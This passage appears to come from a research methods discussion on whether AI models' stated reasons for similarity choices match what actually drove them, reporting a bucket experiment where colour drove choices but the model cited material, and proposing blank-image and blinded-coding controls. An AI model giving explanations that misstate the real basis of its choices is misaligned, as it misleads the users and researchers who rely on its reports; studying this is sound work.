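Changing the material barely affected how often the model picked the original bucket, while changing the colour reduced it by about two thirds. Colour was therefore the main cause, but the model nearly always named the material when explaining that choice. A study that collected only the rationales would have wrongly identified material as the main cause.

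Blank pictures are a useful extra control. If the model still describes colours and shapes in them, its descriptions of real pictures deserve less trust. Nam and colleagues used blank and unrelated pictures this way for mammograms, but the test's usefulness for similarity rationales is an inference.

People should see the same pictures and edits as the models and answer in the same order, choice first and then reason. The THINGS workers only clicked on a picture, so their data don't include reasons. The original and edited versions should go to different people, since someone who remembers the steel bucket may repeat an earlier answer. Whoever sorts the reasons into categories should not know which version the person or model saw, or whether the choice changed.
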